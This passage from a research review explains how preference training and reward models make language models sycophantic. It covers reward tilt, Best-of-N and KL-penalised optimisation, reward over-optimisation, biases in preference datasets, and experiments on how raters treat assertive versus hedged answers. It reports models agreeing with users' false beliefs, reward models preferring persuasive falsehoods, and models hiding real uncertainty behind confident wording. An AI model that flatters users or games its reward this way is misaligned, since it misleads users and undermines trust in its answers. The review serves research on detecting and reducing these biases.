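Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* that this weak-pressure formula has the same form as part of the Price equation in evolutionary biology. In that equation, a trait spreads when it covaries with reproductive success.

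Best-of-N has a similar formula. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers whose reward is no higher than a given answer's. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change equals N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)) if no two draws tie for the highest reward. As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes negligible for all but the highest-ranked answers, so the result increasingly depends on whether those answers agree with the user.

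The 83% figure for best-of-8 is for a reward that depends only on agreement. Real rewards also vary with length, tone and other features. If this other variation were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among both agreeing and non-agreeing answers, best-of-8 would raise the share of agreeing answers only from 20% to about 24%.

The shares at β = 1, 10 and 20 would stay the same, because variation identical in both groups multiplies m₁ and m₀ by the same factor. But β = 10 would then apply far more pressure than best-of-8, since its KL divergence from the base policy would be about 50, compared with 1.2 for best-of-8. How much a small bias grows under a given amount of pressure therefore depends on its size relative to everything else that affects the reward.

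### Why a model that is sure of the answer barely moves

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the base policy's answers agree with the false belief, and it approaches zero when almost all or almost none of them do. If one answer in 1,000 agrees, training at β = 10 raises that to only about five in 1,000. The odds of agreement still grow fivefold, as they did from 20%, but few users would notice. If none of the base policy's answers agree, none of the optimal policy's will either, whatever the value of β, because the optimal policy only reweights answers that the base policy already gives.

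Training therefore has the most effect on questions where the user's hint already sways the model some of the time. How often that happens before preference training is unclear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an early study that found sycophancy in models trained only to continue text, and a later attempt that didn't find it in OpenAI's base models.

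### From raters' choices to the average reward

A pair of answers is mixed if one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic as the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy. They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

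If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two rewards. The average log-odds therefore equal the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues' theorem states only that one quantity is positive exactly when the other is, but their proof shows that they are equal. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In the Great Wall example, both quantities are 0.16.

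Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Together they win 54% of comparisons, as in the Great Wall example. But an answer's reward relative to the correction is its log-odds of winning, which is 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the crude ones. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, which is negative because the crude answers' rewards are so far below the correction's.

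In this case the average reward correctly predicts the direction of training only when the optimisation pressure is very weak. Once β passes about 0.1, agreement becomes more common than in the base policy, because training makes the crude answers rarer and the ordinary agreeing answers still have higher rewards than the corrections. At β = 1, agreement rises from a base share of 20% to 25%.

### How rare answers can reverse the direction

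As optimisation pressure increases, sycophancy can also rise and then fall. In the original example, if one correction in 100 is unusually clear and tactful and has a reward of 1, agreeing answers still have the higher average reward, 0.16 against 0.01. As β increases, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to about 25% near β = 3, then falls back to 20% just below β = 5. By β = 10 it is under 1%, because training has made the clear, tactful correction the usual answer.

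Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this example. Conversely, if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high rewards, strong optimisation pressure can increase sycophancy even though corrections have the higher average reward. The average reward is therefore a reliable guide to the effect of light training, but the highest-scoring answers matter most under heavy training.

### When Bradley-Terry doesn't fit the raters

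If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the raters' choices exactly, the gap in average reward can differ from the mixed-pair statistic, B. Shapira and colleagues prove that

gap in average reward ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

ε is the average error in the fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs. The number δ sets a margin, so that all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The bound needs this margin because log-odds change quickly near 0 and 1. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, but moving from 98% to 99% changes them by 0.70.

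When the bias is small, the bound is useful only if the reward model fits closely. If the bias B is 0.16 and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the error ε must be below 1.4 percentage points for the bound to guarantee that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which the statistic and the fitted gap have opposite signs. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. The statistic is +0.32, mainly because raters choose b over d so often, but the fitted gap is −0.07.

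The fitted reward has the opposite sign because Bradley-Terry fitting matches the number of wins. Agreeing answers win only 48% of mixed comparisons, weighted by how often the base policy gives each answer. The fit can't reproduce the lopsided result between b and d without contradicting the results for other pairs, so it predicts that b wins only 58% of the time. Cycles seem to be uncommon in people's choices, so a reversal this stark may also be uncommon, but the example shows that the statistic alone can't predict the direction of training.

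### Reward tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward tilt occurs on factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged an answer the model had given.

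For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on people's choices, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer. Answers that corrected the user had the higher average on most prompts, so these reward models don't favour agreement in general.

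The 30–40% figure may partly reflect a preference for style as well as agreement. For the agreeing answers, Shapira and colleagues instructed the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers more assertive and encouraging. They say the reward models may have favoured this style, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. In about a fifth of the prompts they list, the user suggests the correct answer, so the figure may also include agreement with true beliefs.

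*One Bias After Another* (2026) controls for style by comparing two answers with the same wording, "The answer is X" and "The answer is Y", after the user has suggested one of them. When the user suggested a wrong answer, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model switched from favouring the correct answer to favouring the wrong one on 20–37% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and a DeBERTa model did so on 55–87%. Some reward models therefore favour agreement even when tone and length are the same, though a bare one-line answer is less like real chatbot output.

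Shapira and colleagues then tested whether reward tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting answers had the higher average reward, then ran best-of-N on each set with a different language model, which was not instructed to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average and fell on those where correcting answers did. The averages came from answers that other models had been instructed to write, so the result suggests that the reward models' preferences carry over to answers written without such instructions.

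This experiment used the same reward models to measure the tilt and to select the answers, so it tests how reward affects behaviour. It doesn't test how raters' choices affect reward, because nobody collected those choices on these pairs. Shapira and colleagues also found more sycophancy in a public model after PPO training than before it. They did not train the model themselves, and the comparison doesn't link the increase to the tilt of any of the three reward models.

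Other training experiments also show that optimisation can increase or reduce sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes training a model to express 20 randomly chosen values, using a written scoring guide for each. In the neutral baseline, the model agreed inappropriately 38% of the time. Rewarding "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement than penalising it, while rewarding "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision" produced less than penalising them.

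### How well the formula predicts real training

The covariance formula describes the optimal policy, which practical training only approximates. Wang and colleagues tested how well the formula works when training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They altered how much a reward model's score depended on features such as headings, bold text, list markers and closing summaries. Before training, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward.

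They then did 54 training runs from six starting policies. Two of their eight altered reward models made answers run to the length limit, so they excluded both models under a rule they had set in advance. For the other six, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes that were forecast to have the same sign at every starting policy. After they fitted one scaling factor per feature, the covariance also explained 82% of the change in headings and bold text, list markers and length. This is strong evidence for the formula, but they didn't test sycophancy, which is harder to detect than a heading.

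The features changed much less than the formula for the optimal policy implies. Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005, which corresponds to β = 200 here. After 200 training steps, the features had moved by about 41 to 49 times the covariance, rather than the predicted 200 times. In separate runs, the early change didn't depend on β, and the later change levelled off below the predicted amount. Real training at β = 10 or β = 20 could therefore stop well short of the 55% and 86% in the example. The learning rate and the number of steps also affect how strongly training optimises the model.

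### Over-optimisation against an imperfect reward

Reward over-optimisation happens when training raises the reward but makes the answers worse by the standard the reward was meant to represent. An early study of this was *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so the study treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and called its score the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, fitted smaller proxy reward models to most of those labels, and optimised language models against the proxies.

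The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold reward followed the curve

gold reward = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a / (2b). Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, for example, and then reward answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

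Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model closer to the base policy but didn't give it a higher gold reward at the same distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

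√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They tested how the gain depends on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the best gold reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. The square root of log M fitted the results well, although log M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Both grow very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the square root of log M by only about 40%.

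Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log M, because developers miss some of the possible gain with less optimisation and risk over-optimising with more. But the relationship between a feature and the true reward can change during training. Wang and colleagues used the covariance to forecast how each altered reward model would change the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward from stronger reward models. Their ranking of six alterations was almost exactly right after 20 to 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end of the 200 steps, the correlation was −0.77, so the order had largely reversed. When they replaced the original reward model with one of three better ones, the ranking stayed correct throughout.

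A bias that raters share is a separate problem from this kind of over-optimisation. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both treat the model that labels the comparisons as the true standard, so a proxy can be wrong only by failing to match that model's labels. Gao et al. note that their setup leaves out labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

In the Great Wall example, a perfect model of the raters would still give the wrong answer a reward 0.16 higher. If researchers used this model as the gold model, the gold reward would rise as the language model became more sycophantic. Stopping early would limit the increase in sycophancy but not prevent it, because the share of agreeing answers starts to rise as soon as β is above zero. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters could make sycophancy worse, because a developer who follows Aouad and colleagues' rule would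 then optimise harder.

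## What preference datasets and their reward models favour

Even a small reward for agreeing with a false belief can make sycophancy much more common after training. To find out whether raters prefer such agreement and reward models score it higher, researchers have analysed the choices in preference datasets and tested reward models on pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first tested five chatbots of the time: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%, often after a correct answer. Developers had trained all five chatbots using human feedback,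 so Sharma and colleagues then examined that feedback.

### Features that predict raters' choices

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 which answer was more truthful, more polite, more assertive, closer to the user's beliefs, and so on. A feature φ was 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. They then fitted

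P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Sharma and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They assume beforehand that most weights are close to zero, so a feature gets a large weight only if the data clearly support it. GPT-4 labelled 24 features, but the weights for agreeing with stated beliefs and with implied beliefs were hard to separate, so they are reported as one.

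The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from its training data. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. A short list of interpretable features therefore predicts these raters' choices about as well as a large network does, though the network may rely on other patterns in the text.

With everything else equal, a single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Going from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest features. It remained so when Sharma and colleagues left out one feature or a sixth of the data at a time, although assertiveness was sometimes stronger.

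If the base policy agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, the optimal policy at β = 10 would agree in 73% with a gap of 0.24, compared with 55% with the gap of 0.16 in the Great Wall example. But raters in this dataset also favoured truthful answers, which counteracts the weight on agreement when the belief is false, so the regression doesn't show that they preferred false answers overall.

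The agreement feature also covers more than sycophancy. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe and one answer contains bacon, the other answer fits the user's preferences better and is simply more helpful. The truthfulness feature relies on GPT-4's labels. Sharma and colleagues checked these by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, but errors that both the labelling model and the rater miss still count as truth. Part of the weight on truthfulness may therefore reflect a preference for plausible answers.

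### Agreement with users who are right

A later analysis from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. A language model first assessed whether the user's claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples.

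The analysis covers three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers that a model had written to reflect diverse values. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

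| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When the two answers differed in agreement, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% figure doesn't hold other features equal, but it is close to the 56% from the regression.

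In HH-RLHF, much of this preference comes from cases where the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal questions in Chatbot Arena, voters leaned towards validation most when the user's claim was invalid. Their leaning also doubled from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while that of HH-RLHF raters fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The Meta researchers conclude that raters have no general preference for flattery, and that the preference depends on who rates and what the instructions ask for.

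The Chatbot Arena results fit the suspicion of Shapira and colleagues that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their topics, the models that wrote the answers and the instructions to raters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

If most users in the data are right, raters have good reason to choose responses that agree with them, but a reward model trained on those choices may also reward agreement with users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* raises this possibility, but the study audited labels and did not train a reward model on them.

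### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

To test the conflict between agreement and truth, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "vaccines are dangerous" to the claim that Georgia grows the most peaches of any US state. They wrote prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. They then sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

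For each misconception, the researchers told a language model to write a paragraph that would deceive a reader into believing it. They generated 4,096 paragraphs and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then compared it with two kinds of correction, using the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

The reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. This figure alone is weak evidence of sycophancy, because the falsehood was a full paragraph and the correction was a single sentence that explained nothing. A paragraph explaining why the belief was wrong usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time.

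Even this comparison favours the falsehood, because it was selected as the best of thousands of attempts and the correction was not. Some of the hardest items are also partly matters of opinion, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing". The 45% therefore measures how the reward model performs on unusually persuasive errors about difficult questions. A model trained hard to maximise a reward might learn to write such errors.

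Sharma and colleagues also showed the falsehoods and the explained corrections to crowd-workers, five for each pair, and told them not to look anything up. The workers generally preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who had stated the belief, so they had no view of their own to defend. Their mistakes more likely came from being unable to tell which paragraph was true, so an independent rater can still reward sycophancy.

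In a final test on this material, the Claude 2 reward model chose from all 4,096 paragraphs written by the model told to deceive, some of which refuted the misconception despite the instruction. On the hardest misconceptions, a selector that always picks a truthful answer if one exists would still return a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. The reward model returned one about 75% of the time, so for roughly half of these misconceptions it chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

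### Differences between datasets

A regression can only find features that somebody thought to include. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learned the features from the data. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed list. The list had 32 features, and a pair used four on average.

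Movva and colleagues used one language model to describe each feature in words, based on pairs in which it was strong, and another to check whether the description held for new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. Four features per pair were enough to recover about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In a set of comparisons where annotators had explained their choices, at least one of the four features matched the explanation 60% of the time, against 33% for four random features.

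Across datasets, raters liked direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance of winning by 48 points, though about 18% of annotators tended to prefer paragraphs.

Many other preferences changed from one dataset to the next:

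- Expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question cost an answer 14 points in HH-RLHF.
- A definite, unqualified answer gained 8 points among Reddit users. Asserting definite opinions lost 8 points in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries discussed contested topics with chatbots.
- Optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points in Community Alignment, while Reddit users preferred answers that stressed drawbacks.
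- Refusing a request cost 31 points in Chatbot Arena, where voters often chose a toxic answer instead.

A developer who mixes these datasets therefore averages over raters who want opposite things. The findings also suggest that people don't always reward assertiveness, since the PRISM participants rated it lower on subjects where neutrality seemed more appropriate.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore show what people like in subjective conversations, but not how often raters choose a pleasing answer over a correct one.

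The features are also only correlated with annotators' choices. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned sustainability did 34 points worse, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of it, even in answers to questions about the environment.

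A few labels can strongly influence a reward model. One model trained on Chatbot Arena votes picked the safest of several answers only 8.9% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 comparisons where raters had most clearly voted against a refusal, then retrained the model. Its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

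What people say they value is an imperfect guide to what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two for 1,396 PRISM participants, who said how much seven qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and the language of refusal, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures of the seven qualities. The text measures of those qualities are only proxies, and a crude proxy makes a quality look less important than it is. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, so some of the taste for long answers is a real preference that varies between people.

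Two other studies support the view that style matters. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly raters' choices were associated with traits of the answers in three preference datasets, where zero means no relationship. Verbosity scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general arena data. Politeness scored 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM, but only 0.01 in the arena data. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people explained why others had chosen particular answers in Chatbot Arena, and a list of 21 reasons covered more than 90% of cases. These explanations are guesses about other people's motives, so they can't establish why the voters chose those answers.

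All of these datasets are public, and some are old. Anthropic published HH-RLHF in 2022, when chatbots made cruder mistakes than they do now. Leading laboratories keep their current preference data private, so outsiders cannot check whether their raters have the same tastes as those in the public datasets.

### Length and formatting with the content fixed

Long answers often contain more useful information than short ones, so a correlation between length and reward may be harmless. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test designed to separate the effects of style from those of content. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one, such as a proof with a mistake in it. Each answer comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown. A reward model passes an item if it scores the acceptable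 answer higher.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its reward only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

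The best reward model overall was an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork. It picked the acceptable answer 89% of the time when that answer also had the more elaborate style, 75% when the styles matched, and 47% when the unacceptable answer was more elaborate. In this last condition, its accuracy was only 28% on mathematics and 31% on code, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so in both subjects it usually chose the more elaborate answer despite its errors.

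One reward model, SOLAR, seems to have favoured plainer answers instead. It chose correctly 69% of the time when the unacceptable answer was more elaborate and 58% when the acceptable one was. Even when the two answers matched in style, the top 20 models were right only 65–75% of the time, which means much of the problem was that they failed to detect errors at all.

Liu and colleagues also compared four reward models trained on different datasets, and the language models trained against them. The reward models that were less influenced by style in chat produced language models whose performance depended less on style. The comparison covers only four reward models, and all the scores date from 2024, so they don't cover the newest reward models.

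RM-Bench includes no human choices between the different styles, so it can't show whether raters or the fitting process caused the bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected both human judgments and reward model scores in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions in a pair had gone through the same process. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data from Skywork scored the same pairs.

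The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often, so the models had learned a real human preference. But on jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, because they favoured both far more than people did.

The training data partly explains the reward models' preference for jargon. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, a preference about as slight as the one in the Great Wall example. Jargon may have accompanied other qualities those raters valued. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon, the reward models still favoured it but people did not. A reward model can therefore add biases to those it learns from raters.

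Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was always rejected. Disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose by 4 for flattery. Because they used the human majority as the standard, their method can't detect a mistake that most raters make.

### Flattery and stated confidence

The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were no more easily swayed by flattery than people, who chose the flattering version about half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as raters, they chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Developers who replace human raters with language models like these could strengthen the bias towards flattery.

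The prompts expressed opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy, and the flattering versions praised the user's insight. Such praise differs from endorsing a factual error. The Skywork reward model in *One Bias After Another* sometimes switched to a user's wrong answer even when the wording was otherwise identical. A reward model can apparently give no extra reward for compliments and still favour a user's factual errors.

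Stated confidence has a clearer effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that when two copies of the same answer had different confidence scores attached, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. Attaching the higher score to the worse of two different answers also made the models choose that answer much more often.

Expressions of certainty and uncertainty also affect reward scores. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added emphasis such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and hedged statements such as "I think" −1.86. In the choices used to train such models, raters did not favour emphatic answers but did disfavour hedged ones. This agrees with the 14-point penalty for uncertainty that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF.

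The bias in these data is mainly against admitting doubt. Raters may have good reason to prefer unhedged answers, since hedged ones are often less useful and a chatbot that knows the answer should give it. But a reward model that penalises every hedge will also penalise those that reflect real uncertainty, and a language model can avoid the penalty by stating uncertain answers confidently.

### Effects on trained models

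Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on three behaviours: giving warmer feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it, changing a factual answer to match the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem.

Best-of-N sampling drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As N grew, the model matched users' guesses less often and repeated fewer of their mistakes about poems. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. A separate 52-billion-parameter model, trained against a different reward model, increasingly gave biased feedback and matched users' guesses, but showed no clear trend in repeating their mistakes.

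The covariance formula is consistent with such differences. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning started from different models, used different prompts and optimized the reward to different degrees, and any of these can change whether the highest-scoring answers are sycophantic.

Sharma and colleagues then gave the same reward model a short preamble in which the user asks for the truth and the assistant promises to provide it. Best-of-N sampling with the preamble gave consistently less sycophantic answers than without it. The reward model could therefore detect sycophancy to some extent, but its ordinary scores reflected it too little. Human raters may not be the only cause of this, because Anthropic trained the reward model on both people's judgements of helpfulness and an AI's judgements of harmlessness.

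Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on the published checkpoints from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

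The preference data leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. In all three model families, the answers raters chose lay further towards agreement, on average, than the ones they rejected. However, the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training, and the datasets that scored highest on this direction all came from supervised fine-tuning.

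This is good evidence that removing bias from preference data would not be enough to remove sycophancy from these models, but weaker evidence that raters' preferences are harmless. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger chatbots wrote much of the material they imitated. Those chatbots had been through preference training, so raters' tastes may have reached the small models through that material. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence because the companies behind the chatbots don't publish their training recipes.

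Preference training also had opposite effects on different kinds of sycophancy. In Tülu 3, it raised agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%. But on mathematics and medicine questions, it made the model less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure, with the rate falling from 50.9% to 45.1%.

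## Experiments on how people rate answers

In preference datasets, raters tend to choose agreeable answers and avoid hedged ones, but the data can't establish why, because agreeable answers may also be clearer or more useful. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing the answer and measuring how ratings change. In most of the experiments below, people rated one answer or conversation at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence of what sways pairwise comparisons.

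### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, first tested how much factual errors affect an overall score. Crowd-workers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Language models wrote most of these texts. A separate group checked the texts for ten kinds of error, and a regression estimated how much each kind lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting material in the prompt lowered it far less.

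The raters may have cared about factual errors but failed to notice them. The overall scores from people who also checked for errors were more closely related to the errors than the raters' scores were, which suggests that inattention is part of the problem.

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The models wrote 1,500 answers, some without a style instruction. One group of crowd-workers rated the answers' quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

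The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowd-workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd-workers missed errors in every style of answer but missed the most in assertive answers. They marked cautious answers as wrong three times as often as assertive ones, even though the researchers found more errors in the assertive answers.

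The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per style. The percentages correspond to about 14 wrong answers out of 57 in the assertive style and 6 out of 48 in the cautious style, a difference that could be due to chance. The crowd-workers' failure to spot errors in assertive answers is much too large to be due to chance.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and were sometimes less useful. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious answer contained a disclaimer about limited knowledge of the drink and instructions for making ordinary gin instead. Crowd-workers gave cautious answers the lowest quality ratings, and the answers probably deserved some of that penalty.

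Across all the answers, assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say the causal direction is unclear, because confidence may make an answer seem better, or a good answer may seem more confident. Their hidden instructions are better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers chose the style. Asking for an assertive style raised quality ratings only slightly, while asking for a cautious one lowered them more.

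### Hedged and confident wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* describes an experiment that better isolates the effect of wording, because participants had to respond before seeing the answer itself. They played a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI agent called Marvin. They saw a question and only the beginning of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

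The 25 participants relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the wording expressed certainty and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. They also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." about 90% of the time, so a model's answer can seem certain without explicitly expressing certainty.

Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds in which they saw the full answer and learned after each round whether it was right. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin expressed doubt only about wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with confidence during the first 20 rounds. Players relied on those answers 73% of the time, and their decisions were still only 86% correct in the later rounds, when Marvin's wording was reliable again. In a version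 where Marvin instead gave five correct answers with too much doubt, players recovered fully, to 98%.

This experiment measured reliance, which differs from approval because someone could decide to check a hedged answer and still appreciate the warning. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two experiments, by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

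These results are compatible with raters' dislike of hedging. Marvin's players found out which answers were wrong, so they could learn the value of hedging. A rater who chooses between two answers usually doesn't find out whether either is wrong.

### Answers that side with the user

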